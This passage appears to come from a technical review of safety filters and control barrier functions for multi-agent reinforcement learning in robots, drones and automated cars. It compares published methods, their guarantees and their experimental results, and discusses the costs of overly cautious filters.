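$$\begin{pmatrix}a\\ u_\mu\end{pmatrix}=-J^{\dagger}\psi-\lambda J^{\dagger}c+B\,u_{\text{ref}}.$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the two actions affect $c$, and $J^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse. The first term cancels $\psi$, the change in $c$ that the agent doesn't control, such as that caused by a neighbour's motion. The second corrects small numerical errors at a rate set by $\lambda$. The third converts the proposed action $u_{\text{ref}}$ into movement along the manifold, because $B$ contains only directions that leave $c$ unchanged.

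If a robot drives towards a wall and controls its speed directly, then with $\alpha(\mu)=\mu$ and the simplest choice of $B$, a proposed speed of 1 m/s becomes $\mu/\sqrt{1+\mu^2}$. The resulting speed is 0.89 m/s at a margin $\mu$ of 2 m and 0.45 m/s at 0.5 m, and it approaches zero at the boundary. A barrier filter with a gain of 0.5 would not change the proposal at 2 m, so the manifold controller intervenes earlier here, though only slightly.

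For a pair of agents, the required separation includes their braking distance. Guo and colleagues prove that agents that start on their manifolds never violate a constraint. The main assumptions are that

- the controller acts continuously, and the required actions are within the agent's limits;
- each agent observes the positions and velocities of all the neighbours that matter;
- the constraints active at any moment are independent of one another, so there can be no more of them than the agent has control dimensions.

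The last assumption excludes difficult cases. The middle robot on the line has one control dimension and two active constraints, so the theorem does not apply to it. An agent on a plane has two control dimensions, but two neighbours on exactly opposite sides still violate the assumption because their constraints push in opposite directions. The second assumption is also too weak for agents that control their accelerations. Their braking distance depends on speed, so $\psi$ includes the neighbour's present acceleration, which its position and velocity do not determine.

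The method performed well in six simulated environments. Three agents trained with three obstacles in two dimensions or six in three dimensions. An agent counts as safe if it never breaks the rule during an episode, and as successful if it also reaches its goal.

| Environment | Safe, no safe controller | Safe, safe controller only | Safe, full method | Successful, safe controller only | Successful, full method |
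|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all goals | 32.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 49.2% | 87.3% |
| One fixed goal each | 62.4% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| Form a line | 33.3% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 85.8% |
| Bicycle dynamics | 61.0% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| Simplified drones | 74.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 42.9% | 93.7% |
| Crazyflie drones | 74.2% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 99.2% |

The safe controller prevents most violations, and the learned subgoals contribute most to the agents reaching their goals. The subgoals also reduce the remaining violations, probably because they keep the agents out of crowded situations. They helped least when each agent had a fixed goal.

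Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to conditions the theorem does not cover. The controller acts in discrete steps, considers only the three nearest agents or obstacles, sometimes faces more active constraints than control dimensions, and relies on estimates of its neighbours' states. Safety still stayed close to 100 per cent when they increased the number of agents or obstacles to as many as 21 without retraining.

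The estimated training time was 9.4 hours, compared with 136.8 hours for a barrier filter that solves quadratic programs. Training may also be more stable than in HMARL-CBF because the low level is fixed, so the effect of a subgoal does not change while the high-level policy learns. The experiments do not include HMARL-CBF, so they do not show which method performs better.

### A network that imitates the filter

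Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, avoid solving the program in operation by training a network to imitate it. They first train a task policy with MAPPO and then freeze it. A graph neural network learns a correction, and each agent carries out

$$u_i=u_{\text{ref},i}+\lambda\,u_{\text{corr},i},$$

where $u_{\text{ref},i}$ is the frozen policy's action and $\lambda$ scales the correction. As in GCBF+, a quadratic program supplies the actions to imitate during training, and the method also learns a barrier value. Because dangerous states are rare in the data, the algorithm stores them separately and includes a fixed share of them in every batch.

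The researchers tested the method on a standard task in which agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding or leaving the area:

| | Violation rate | Landmarks covered | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraints | 31.2% | 84.8% | −900 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% | −960 |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% | −1,019 |
| MAPPO with learned correction | 3.3% | 82.9% | −938 |

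The correction removed about nine-tenths of the violations while reducing task performance only slightly. MACPO had slightly fewer violations, but the difference was smaller than the variation between results, and it covered far fewer landmarks. The paper claims a theoretical guarantee of zero violations, which neither the method nor the results support, because the network only approximates the program and some violations remained. The violation rate is also hard to interpret because the paper defines it as one minus the share of landmarks covered, which does not match the published figures.

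### Training with a filter and deploying without one

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) train a single policy to handle both the task and safety. A central barrier filter protects the team during training. It solves a quadratic program with one constraint for every pair of agents, which means 3 constraints for a team of three and 190 for a team of twenty. It also needs every agent's state and proposed action. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without a filter or communication.

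Aliasing makes this difficult for a standard algorithm. Soft actor-critic (SAC) shifts its policy towards the proposals its critic values most, and the critic overvalues the unsafe ones. Gadipudi and colleagues used SAC to train three agents among four obstacles with the filter in place. After they removed the filter, the agents collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes.

The new method uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from actions that the agents have actually carried out. In each update, the algorithm

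1. trains a critic $Q$ to predict the return of each executed action;
2. trains a second network $V$ to predict the value of a situation, with more weight on the actions that turned out well;
3. trains the policy to imitate the executed actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta A}$, where $A=Q-V$ is its advantage over what is usual in that situation.

Every action the policy imitates has passed through the filter, and the algorithm gives extra weight to steps where the filter intervened. IQL never evaluates untried actions, so it does not need to run the filter to find out how it would change them. The researchers estimate that some alternative methods would need 8,192 filter calls per simulation step, or about 3 seconds of computation.

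IQL does not solve the second problem, the missing near-collisions. The researchers therefore generate such states artificially. In 40 per cent of the examples, they place agents within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or one another, heading towards it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with random changes. For each state $x$, a simple controller proposes actions towards the goals, and the filter corrects them to give a label $y_i(x)$ for each agent. The policy $\pi$ learns to match the labels by minimising

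$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_x\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\|\frac{\pi(o_i)-y_i(x)}{u_{\max}}\Big\|^2\Big],$$

where $o_i$ is agent $i$'s observation and $u_{\max}$ the largest possible action. The agents never carry out these actions, so they can learn how to escape from a near-collision without having one. Gadipudi and colleagues call this step filter distillation.

### From the training loss to the barrier value

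A series of bounds connects the distillation loss to safety after the filter is gone. It applies most directly to single integrators, meaning agents that control their velocities directly. Each constraint $c$ has a barrier $h_c$ with an extra margin $\rho_c$, so a collision occurs only if $h_c$ falls below $-\rho_c$. The residual is the amount by which the policy breaks the barrier condition:

$$\nu_c=\max\{0,\ -\alpha h_c-\dot h_c\}.$$

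The first bound says that a small loss means a small average distance $e$ between the policy's joint action and the filter's: the mean of $e^2$ is at most $n\,u_{\max}^2\,\mathcal L$. The second follows from the fact that the filter's action satisfies the barrier condition. A policy whose action differs from it by $e$ can break the condition by at most

$$\nu_c\le\|\nabla h_c\|\,e+\epsilon_c.$$

The slope $\|\nabla h_c\|$ is 1 for obstacles and walls and $\sqrt2$ for pairs of agents. The last term, $\epsilon_c$, is the label's own violation, which is zero for single integrators inside the safe set.

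The third bound limits how far the barrier can fall in one time step $\Delta t$:

$$h_c(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h_c(x_t)-\Delta t\,\nu_c(x_t).$$

It is exact because distance is a convex function of position, so an agent moving in a straight line never ends up closer to an obstacle than the initial slope predicts. Applying the bound repeatedly gives a geometric series. If the team starts in the safe set and the residual never exceeds $\bar\nu$, then $h_c$ never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$.

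The policy's error therefore acts like a disturbance with a known limit. In the experiments, the gain is 3 per second and the extra margin for obstacles is 0.075 m. A policy that always lets the margin shrink 0.15 m/s too fast loses at most 0.05 m, so it does not collide. For obstacles, this excess rate, or residual, can be at most 0.225 m/s. Errors do not accumulate, because their effect shrinks by 15 per cent with each 0.05 s step, leaving only about 4 per cent after one second.

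A small average loss does not rule out large errors in particular states. To bound the probability of a collision, Gadipudi and colleagues assume coverage: the deployed team visits no group of states more than $C$ times as often as the distillation data does. The probability that the team is in collision on constraint $c$ at any given step is then at most

$$\frac{C\;\mathbb E[\nu_c^2]}{(\alpha\rho_c)^2},$$

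where the average is over the distillation data. The proof first bounds the average size of the discounted sum of past residuals, then uses Markov's inequality to limit how often that sum can exceed $\rho_c$.

This bound is weak in practice. For single integrators with local sensing, five agents and four obstacles, the typical residual on the distillation data was 0.05 m/s. With $C=1$, the bound for an obstacle is about 5 per cent per step. The sum over an episode of up to 1,000 steps exceeds 100 per cent, although collisions occurred in only 0.7 per cent of the test episodes. The researchers also could not measure coverage until they had deployed the policies in simulation. The loss may be more useful for comparing policies. Among 21 single-integrator policies, those with a lower loss tended to have fewer collisions (rank correlation 0.86).

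Only the link from the policy's error to the residual carries over unchanged to double integrators, which control their accelerations. The bounds on the barrier and the collision probability hold only for single integrators. A weaker theorem for double integrators adds an error from the discrete time steps. In a simulated worst case, this error used up 0.08 to 0.10 m of a 0.1 m margin, so the researchers rely on tests for these agents. Because these agents' filter may relax its constraints, the researchers claim no guarantee for them even during training, though no training run had a collision.

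Local sensing also prevents a policy from matching every label from the central filter, because the label for one agent depends on its neighbour's proposed action, which the agent can't observe. But safety doesn't require an exact match. For single integrators, each agent in a pair can take responsibility for half of the barrier condition. If every agent violates its half by less than $\tfrac12\alpha\rho_{\text{pair}}$, which is 0.3 m/s here, no two agents collide. The sensing radius of 2.5 m is just large enough that neighbours beyond it can't affect an agent's half of the condition.

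### How the policies performed without a filter

Gadipudi and colleagues tested the policies in a 10 by 10 m arena, where agents start on a circle and cross to the opposite side between obstacles. They compared them with CBF-RL, a single-agent method that they extended to teams, which trains with the same filter and adds rewards for respecting the barrier condition. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, with 300 episodes per entry:

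| Agents / obstacles | Dynamics | New method, local sensing | New method, full observation | CBF-RL, local sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 | Single integrator | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 1 / 4 | Double integrator | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 3 / 2 | Single integrator | 0% | 0% | 5.7% |
| 3 / 2 | Double integrator | 0% | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 3 / 4 | Single integrator | 0% | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| 3 / 4 | Double integrator | 0% | 8.3% | 44.0% |

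The local-sensing policies had no collisions in any of the 1,800 episodes. This result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1 per cent in any one row. In the hardest scenes, 93 to 95 per cent of the agents reached their goals, about as many as with the filter.

The paper concludes that local sensing is safer, because agents with full observation cut through narrow gaps between obstacles while agents with local sensing waited. But the two groups also used different networks. The local-sensing network still had no collisions with three double integrators and four obstacles when its sensing range was unlimited. The type of network may therefore explain more of the difference than the sensing range does.

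They also tested parts of the method separately, using double integrators with local sensing. The last two columns show the same policies in a team of 16, without retraining:

| Training | Collisions, 3 agents | Goals, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents | Goals, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
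| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Learning only from executed actions prevents most of the damage from aliasing, but distillation contributes more to safety, especially in crowds. Once SAC has distillation too, IQL's advantage shrinks to 13 versus 7 per cent in the larger team. The designer can also trade safety against reaching goals by changing the weight of distillation. Doubling the weight cut collisions among 16 agents to 1.3 per cent. Reducing it to a fifth of its original value helped teams of three reach more goals, but raised collisions among 16 agents to 36 per cent.

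Policies trained with three agents had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With random starting positions and goals, 3.3 per cent of episodes with twenty agents had a collision. These tests used only two obstacles. In one of the other, much harder scenes, which had eight obstacles, a full-observation policy for three single integrators collided in 98 per cent of test episodes.

The policy takes 0.6 ms per agent, whatever the size of the team. The joint filter takes 0.3 ms for three agents and 16.9 ms for twenty, which is about a third of the 50 ms available per step. Collecting every agent's state takes additional time. So for small teams, the main benefit of removing the filter is that the agents no longer have to communicate. The paper does not compare its policies with a small filter on each agent, which would also remove the need for a central program.

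The researchers flew three or five Crazyflie drones without a filter, using motion capture in place of onboard sensors. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow opening between obstacles, and the policy steered them towards each other until they touched.

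## What caution costs and what a guarantee is worth

Removing a safety filter saves computation and communication. A filter that stays in place can also hinder the agents less if it blocks fewer harmless actions, and how much less depends on which actions it allows again. The strength of the safety guarantee matters too, because some of the caution is needed for protection that a weaker guarantee would not include.

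### Two measures of permissiveness

The simplest measure of permissiveness is the share of actions that a filter leaves available. Adalat and colleagues define it for each agent $i$ in each state as

$$\rho_i=\frac{\text{number of actions in agent } i\text{'s mask}}{\text{number of actions available without a shield}}.$$

The other measure is whether an optimal safe policy survives, meaning that the filter never blocks any action this policy takes.

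The two measures can conflict. Suppose the team at the doorway earns 10 if robot 1 enters with its urgent delivery while robot 2 waits, 4 if robot 2 enters while robot 1 waits, and nothing if both wait.

| Robot 1 may | Robot 2 may | Share of actions left (robot 1, robot 2) | Best possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | wait or enter | 50%, 100% | 4 |
| wait or enter | wait | 100%, 50% | 10 |
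| enter | wait | 50%, 50% | 10 |

The masks in the last row leave the fewest actions, but they keep the best joint action and there is nothing left to learn.

A stricter rule can help even more in a larger team. Suppose ten robots can each turn left or right, every combination is safe, and the team earns a reward only if all of them turn left. If they explore at random, they find the reward on average once in 1,024 attempts. If a rule requires nine of them to turn left, they find it once in two.

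Adalat and colleagues make the same argument, so their bandit algorithm ranks contracts by the team's return and ignores the share of actions each contract leaves available. In their foraging task, they switched off the bonus for trying neglected contracts because some contracts in the library were safe but earned little. Their comparisons don't separate the benefit of easier learning from the benefit of access to better joint actions.

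The average share of actions that a shield permits also does not show where it blocks them. The decomposed shields of Melcer and colleagues permitted almost as many joint actions on average as the centralised shield, but they were stricter where agents were close together and coordination mattered most.

### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a filter need not reduce the return that a fully trained agent can achieve. The theorem concerns a perfect filter $\phi$, which turns a proposed action $a$ in state $s$ into the action $\phi(s,a)$. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions that are certain to keep the system in its largest safe set. A perfect filter has two properties:

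- its output is always in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$;
- it leaves every action in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ unchanged.

The proof compares two problems. In the filtered problem the agent may propose anything, and the best achievable value satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big]\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the filtered action. In the other problem the agent chooses directly from $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. The outputs of a perfect filter are exactly the actions in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, so both problems have the same maximum in every state. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the equation has only one solution, and the two optimal values are equal. If training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered problem, the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

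By the same argument, training with a stricter filter that is still valid leads to the best policy that filter permits. The exact reduction in value is therefore the optimal value with a perfect filter minus the optimal value with the stricter one. At the doorway, this reduction is 6 if the masks give robot 2 the right of way, and zero if they give it to robot 1, however few actions they permit. The theorem covers only the end of training and does not bound how long training takes.

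The researchers tested the idea with a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle between walls. One version used a predictive filter, which accepted an action only if a learned fallback policy could then bring the car almost to a stop within 100 steps. This version had no violations in five training runs on each task. Another version used a neural network's estimate of the safety value and had some violations, though fewer than the two methods without a filter.

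Both versions eventually earned at least as much reward as the methods without a filter. On the circle task, the predictive filter also made learning faster, probably because it prevented crashes from which the car would have learned little about driving fast. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, since both depended on learned networks. The results suggest that a nearly perfect filter can be good enough, at least for one car that can stop.

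### Which premises fail for a team

Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem rests on six premises:

| Premise | In a decentralised team with partial observation |
|---|---|
| Rewards are bounded, and the rewards and dynamics do not change over time | Fails from each agent's point of view, because its teammates are learning too |
| Every training episode starts in the largest safe set | Can hold in a simulator, if the designer can recognise leaky corners |
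| A perfect filter exists and stays the same | Usually fails |
| The policy observes the full state | Fails |
| The learning algorithm converges on ordinary MDPs | Does not help, because the team faces a Dec-POMDP |
| The same filter runs during and after training | Holds only if the agents can run the filter without a central computer |

The perfect filter is the hardest assumption to defend, because local permissions usually exclude some safe joint actions, as in the doorway example, and partial observation excludes more.

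Centralised training can make the learning problem stable again, but the deployed agents must still act on their own observations. Adalat and colleagues' optimality theorem covers decentralised masks, but it also assumes that the policies observe the full state. The 2025 theorem's guarantee of safety during training applies best to this setting, because it requires a filter that blocks every unsafe action but may also block some safe ones.

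### Settings that exchange caution for performance

Most filters have settings that a designer can adjust:

| Setting | More cautious choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier gain | Lower | Two speed-controlled robots closing at 2 m/s begin to slow at a gap of 5 m with a gain of 0.5, and at 2 m with a gain of 2 |
| Margin | Larger | Raising the safety value that Hu's filter requires from 0.1 to 0.7 raises the certified safety rate from 97.34% to 98.7%, but the car rejects more starts |
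| Risk level | Lower | With a position uncertainty of 5 cm, a risk of 5% needs 8 cm of extra distance, 0.1% needs 15 cm and one in a million needs 24 cm |
| Confidence level | Higher | The same 20,000 tests certify about 97.6% safety with 95% confidence, and 97.34% with 99.999% confidence |
| Share of responsibility | Less reliance on others | With a closing-speed budget of 1 m/s, a robot may drive at 0.5 m/s if the other keeps to half, but must stand still if the other may use all of it |

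The confidence level is the only one of these settings that doesn't directly change what the robots do. It changes what the designer may claim about them, and affects their behaviour only if the designer adds a margin to compensate for a lower certified rate. The gain need not be constant. Garg and colleagues describe methods that adjust the barrier condition's parameters during operation to make the filter less conservative.

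A recent filter for self-driving cars has several of these settings and still keeps a firm guarantee. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, have each car predict what would happen if all the cars braked to a standstill along their routes. For each pair of cars, the smallest margin in this prediction is the backup value $B$. The filter requires

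$$B(\text{next state})\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,B(\text{present state}),$$

where the decay rate $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, plays the part of the barrier gain. Braking always satisfies this condition, so the filter always has a solution.

Suppose $B$ is 2 m and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The pair may use 0.2 m of margin in the next step, and with equal shares each car may use 0.1 m. If one car's action would use 0.15 m and the other's 0.05 m, the total is within the budget, but the filter still blocks the first car's action. Xu and colleagues call this the price of not exchanging controls. Any shares that add to one are equally safe, so the designer can choose them for performance.

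The shape the filter assumes for each car matters at least as much. The simulated cars are 4.6 m long and 2 m wide. With a required clearance of 10 cm, two cars can pass side by side with their centres 2.1 m apart if the filter treats them as rectangles. If it treats each car as the smallest circle that covers it, the centres have to be 5.1 m apart, which rules out passing on most two-lane roads. Xu and colleagues warn that such approximations can cause deadlocks.

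### How separate margins add up

A real team needs protection against several kinds of error at once. Garg and colleagues treat disturbances, errors in state estimates, delays between control updates and adversarial agents separately in their tutorial, so a designer who wants to guard against all of them has to combine the margins.

Take the two speed-controlled robots again, with a gain of 0.5 per second, a minimum distance of 1 m and a measured gap of 3 m. Suppose that the true gap may be 0.2 m smaller than measured, that slipping wheels may add 0.1 m/s to the closing speed, and that the other robot may drive towards this one at 1 m/s. The permitted speed is then

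$$a_1\ \le\ 0.5\,(3-0.2-1)-0.1-1=-0.2\ \text{m/s}.$$

The table adds one allowance at a time. In the first three rows, the robots share the closing speed equally.

| Allowances included | Permitted speed towards the other robot at 3 m | Smallest measured gap at which the robot may stand still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 m/s | 1.0 m |
| Sensing | 0.45 m/s | 1.2 m |
| Sensing and slipping | 0.40 m/s | 1.4 m |
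| Sensing, slipping and an uncooperative teammate | −0.20 m/s | 3.4 m |

With all the allowances, the robot has to back away from a neighbour 3 m away, even if that neighbour is standing still and the measurement is exact. The allowances for sensing error and slipping together lower the permitted approach speed by 0.1 m/s, and assuming the worst of the neighbour lowers it by another 0.6 m/s. Exchanging messages, or learning what a neighbour intends, can therefore recover far more speed here than a better sensor.

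The robot needs the full allowance only if the sensing and slipping errors are both at their worst at the same moment. The filter reserves 0.1 m/s for each, or 0.2 m/s in total. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, they partly cancel, and a reserve of 0.14 m/s would cover the combined error as reliably as 0.1 m/s covers each error alone. The robots could then drive slightly faster, but the guarantee would be probabilistic.

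### Grades of guarantee

Guarantees differ both in what they promise and in what they assume:

| What the guarantee promises | Example | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole team never breaks the rule | Braking filter of Xu and colleagues | A car moves differently from the model, or a message is late |
| One pair never breaks the rule | Pairwise filter of Choi and colleagues | A third agent forces one of the pair to act differently |
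| A violation is unlikely at each step | Chance constraints of Safaoui and colleagues | The noise is larger than assumed or not Gaussian |
| A violation is unlikely in each encounter | Certificate of Hu | Real encounters differ from the simulated ones |
| Wrong predictions stay below a long-run share | Adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues | The learned safety value does not reflect real danger |
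| Violations were rare in tests | Filter-free policies of Gadipudi and colleagues | Conditions differ from the tests |

The promises become weaker from top to bottom, but the assumptions do not become weaker in the same order. The filter of Xu and colleagues has the strongest promise, and it avoids leaky corners because no car relies on another to get out of its way. However, the proof requires that

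- the cars move exactly as the model predicts;
- the team starts in a state from which collisions are avoidable, and every car that joins later keeps it that way;
- all the cars cooperate and share their states and routes without delay.

The proof also covers only the moments when the filter acts, ten times per second. At the speed limit of 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m between them.

The experiments hardly tested these assumptions. In simulations based on recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the median travel time with the filter was 14 per cent shorter than the human drivers', and there were no collisions. This is good evidence that the filter is not too cautious for dense traffic. But the simulator moved the cars with the same equations that the filter used to predict their motion, so the results don't show what happens when those equations are wrong.

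Probabilistic guarantees also need to state the period they cover. A risk of one in 100,000 per step allows a risk of up to 1 per cent over an episode of 1,000 steps. Hu's certified failure rate of 0.79 per cent applies to one encounter of 10 seconds. If a car had 100 such encounters, the expected number of failures could be as high as 0.79.

### What a clean record proves

The policies that Gadipudi and colleagues tested without a filter had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, but this does not mean that their collision rate is zero. If the true rate per episode is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the probability of a clean record is $(1-p)^{1800}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

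$$p=1-0.05^{1/1800}\approx 0.0017.$$

With 95 per cent confidence, the collision rate is therefore at most about 0.17 per cent, or one collision in 600 episodes. This limit comes from the formula Hu uses for certification, with zero failures. When no collisions occur, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of episodes. A single collision would have raised it to 0.26 per cent.

A policy can also get a clean record by chance. One that collides on average once in 1,000 episodes would still complete 1,800 episodes without a collision about one time in six.

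The limit applies to the average over the mix of conditions tested. Gadipudi and colleagues describe all 1,800 episodes as involving several agents, but 600 had only one. The 1,200 episodes with three agents alone give a limit of 0.25 per cent.

Each combination of team size, obstacles and dynamics had 300 episodes, split between three random seeds. If each seed was a separate training run, the result is much less informative about the next training run, because three clean runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with up to 63 per cent of runs producing a policy that would fail the same test.

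The limit also does not hold under other conditions. When policies trained by the same method for three agents were used with a team of 16, agents collided in 7 per cent of episodes.

An episode lasts at most 50 seconds, so the 1,800 episodes cover no more than 25 hours. Even 25 hours of testing could not rule out a rate of about one collision every eight hours. Jet aircraft have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and showing such a rate by testing alone would take nearly 2 billion hours without a collision. For rates this low, designers need an argument from a model as well as test results.

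### When caution is itself a danger

Robots in gridlock keep their distance, so they don't break a separation rule. When agents used Yang and Yoshida's cautious shield, for example, none collided but few reached their targets. Gridlock can still be dangerous because of things the rule leaves out, such as a hovering drone's battery running down or an ambulance being stuck behind stopped cars. Experiments usually record gridlock as lost performance, so they show that excessive caution can cause it but not how much harm it does.

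The argument is stronger for fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in midair and so lack the safe last resort that the predictive filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* depended on. In tests by Kim and colleagues, some vehicles that could not stop collided after failing to make progress.

Delay also lengthens the time at risk. When Choi and colleagues simulated 16 air taxis on crossing routes, the slowest and fastest policies had almost the same near-collision rate, but trips took about 50 per cent longer with the slowest policy. If these rates are shares of flight time, the average trip included 0.57 seconds of near-collision with the slowest policy and 0.37 seconds with the fastest.

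Hu's experiments seem to be a more direct example, because the filter that always assumed the worst was less safe than the more permissive one. They show that designing a filter for the worst case does not guarantee safety when the designer can only approximate that filter. They do not prove that caution caused the failures, since both filters were only neural approximations.

Operators may also switch off a filter that keeps interfering with their work. Experiments on simulated robots can't measure how often this would happen, but they do show what could follow. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained some simulated robots with only a filter and others with both a filter and rewards for safe behaviour. Robots trained with only the filter performed well with it on but much worse with it off, whereas those trained with both could still reach their goals without it. An operator who switches off an overcautious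 filter may therefore be left with a policy that has never learned to avoid collisions by itself.

The main objection to more permissive filters is that they depend more heavily on their models. Hu's permissive filter allows more because it rules out actions the other person is unlikely to take. In the 20,000 encounters used for direct verification, this inference was wrong in 475, and 338 of those (71 per cent) ended in a safety failure. When the inference was right, the failure rate was 0.5 per cent.

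Weak brakes have a similar effect on the two robots that control their accelerations. The most permissive filter lets them approach each other at 2 m/s when they are 3 m apart, since they can brake at a combined 1 m/s² and stop exactly 1 m apart. If the brakes deliver only 0.9 m/s², the robots stop 0.78 m apart, closer than the 1 m minimum. The hand-made barrier described earlier is more cautious than it needs to be with full braking and permits only 1 m/s at the same gap. That extra caution keeps the robots 2.4 m apart even with the weaker brakes, although the designer didn't plan for this error.

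A designer who suspects that the brakes are weak can get the same protection with a smaller gap by computing the permissive filter for braking at 0.9 m/s². The filter then allows a closing speed of 2 m/s at a gap of 3.2 m, while the hand-made barrier requires 5 m. The extra 1.8 m is unnecessary if weak brakes are the only problem, but it might prevent a collision if the robots also react late.
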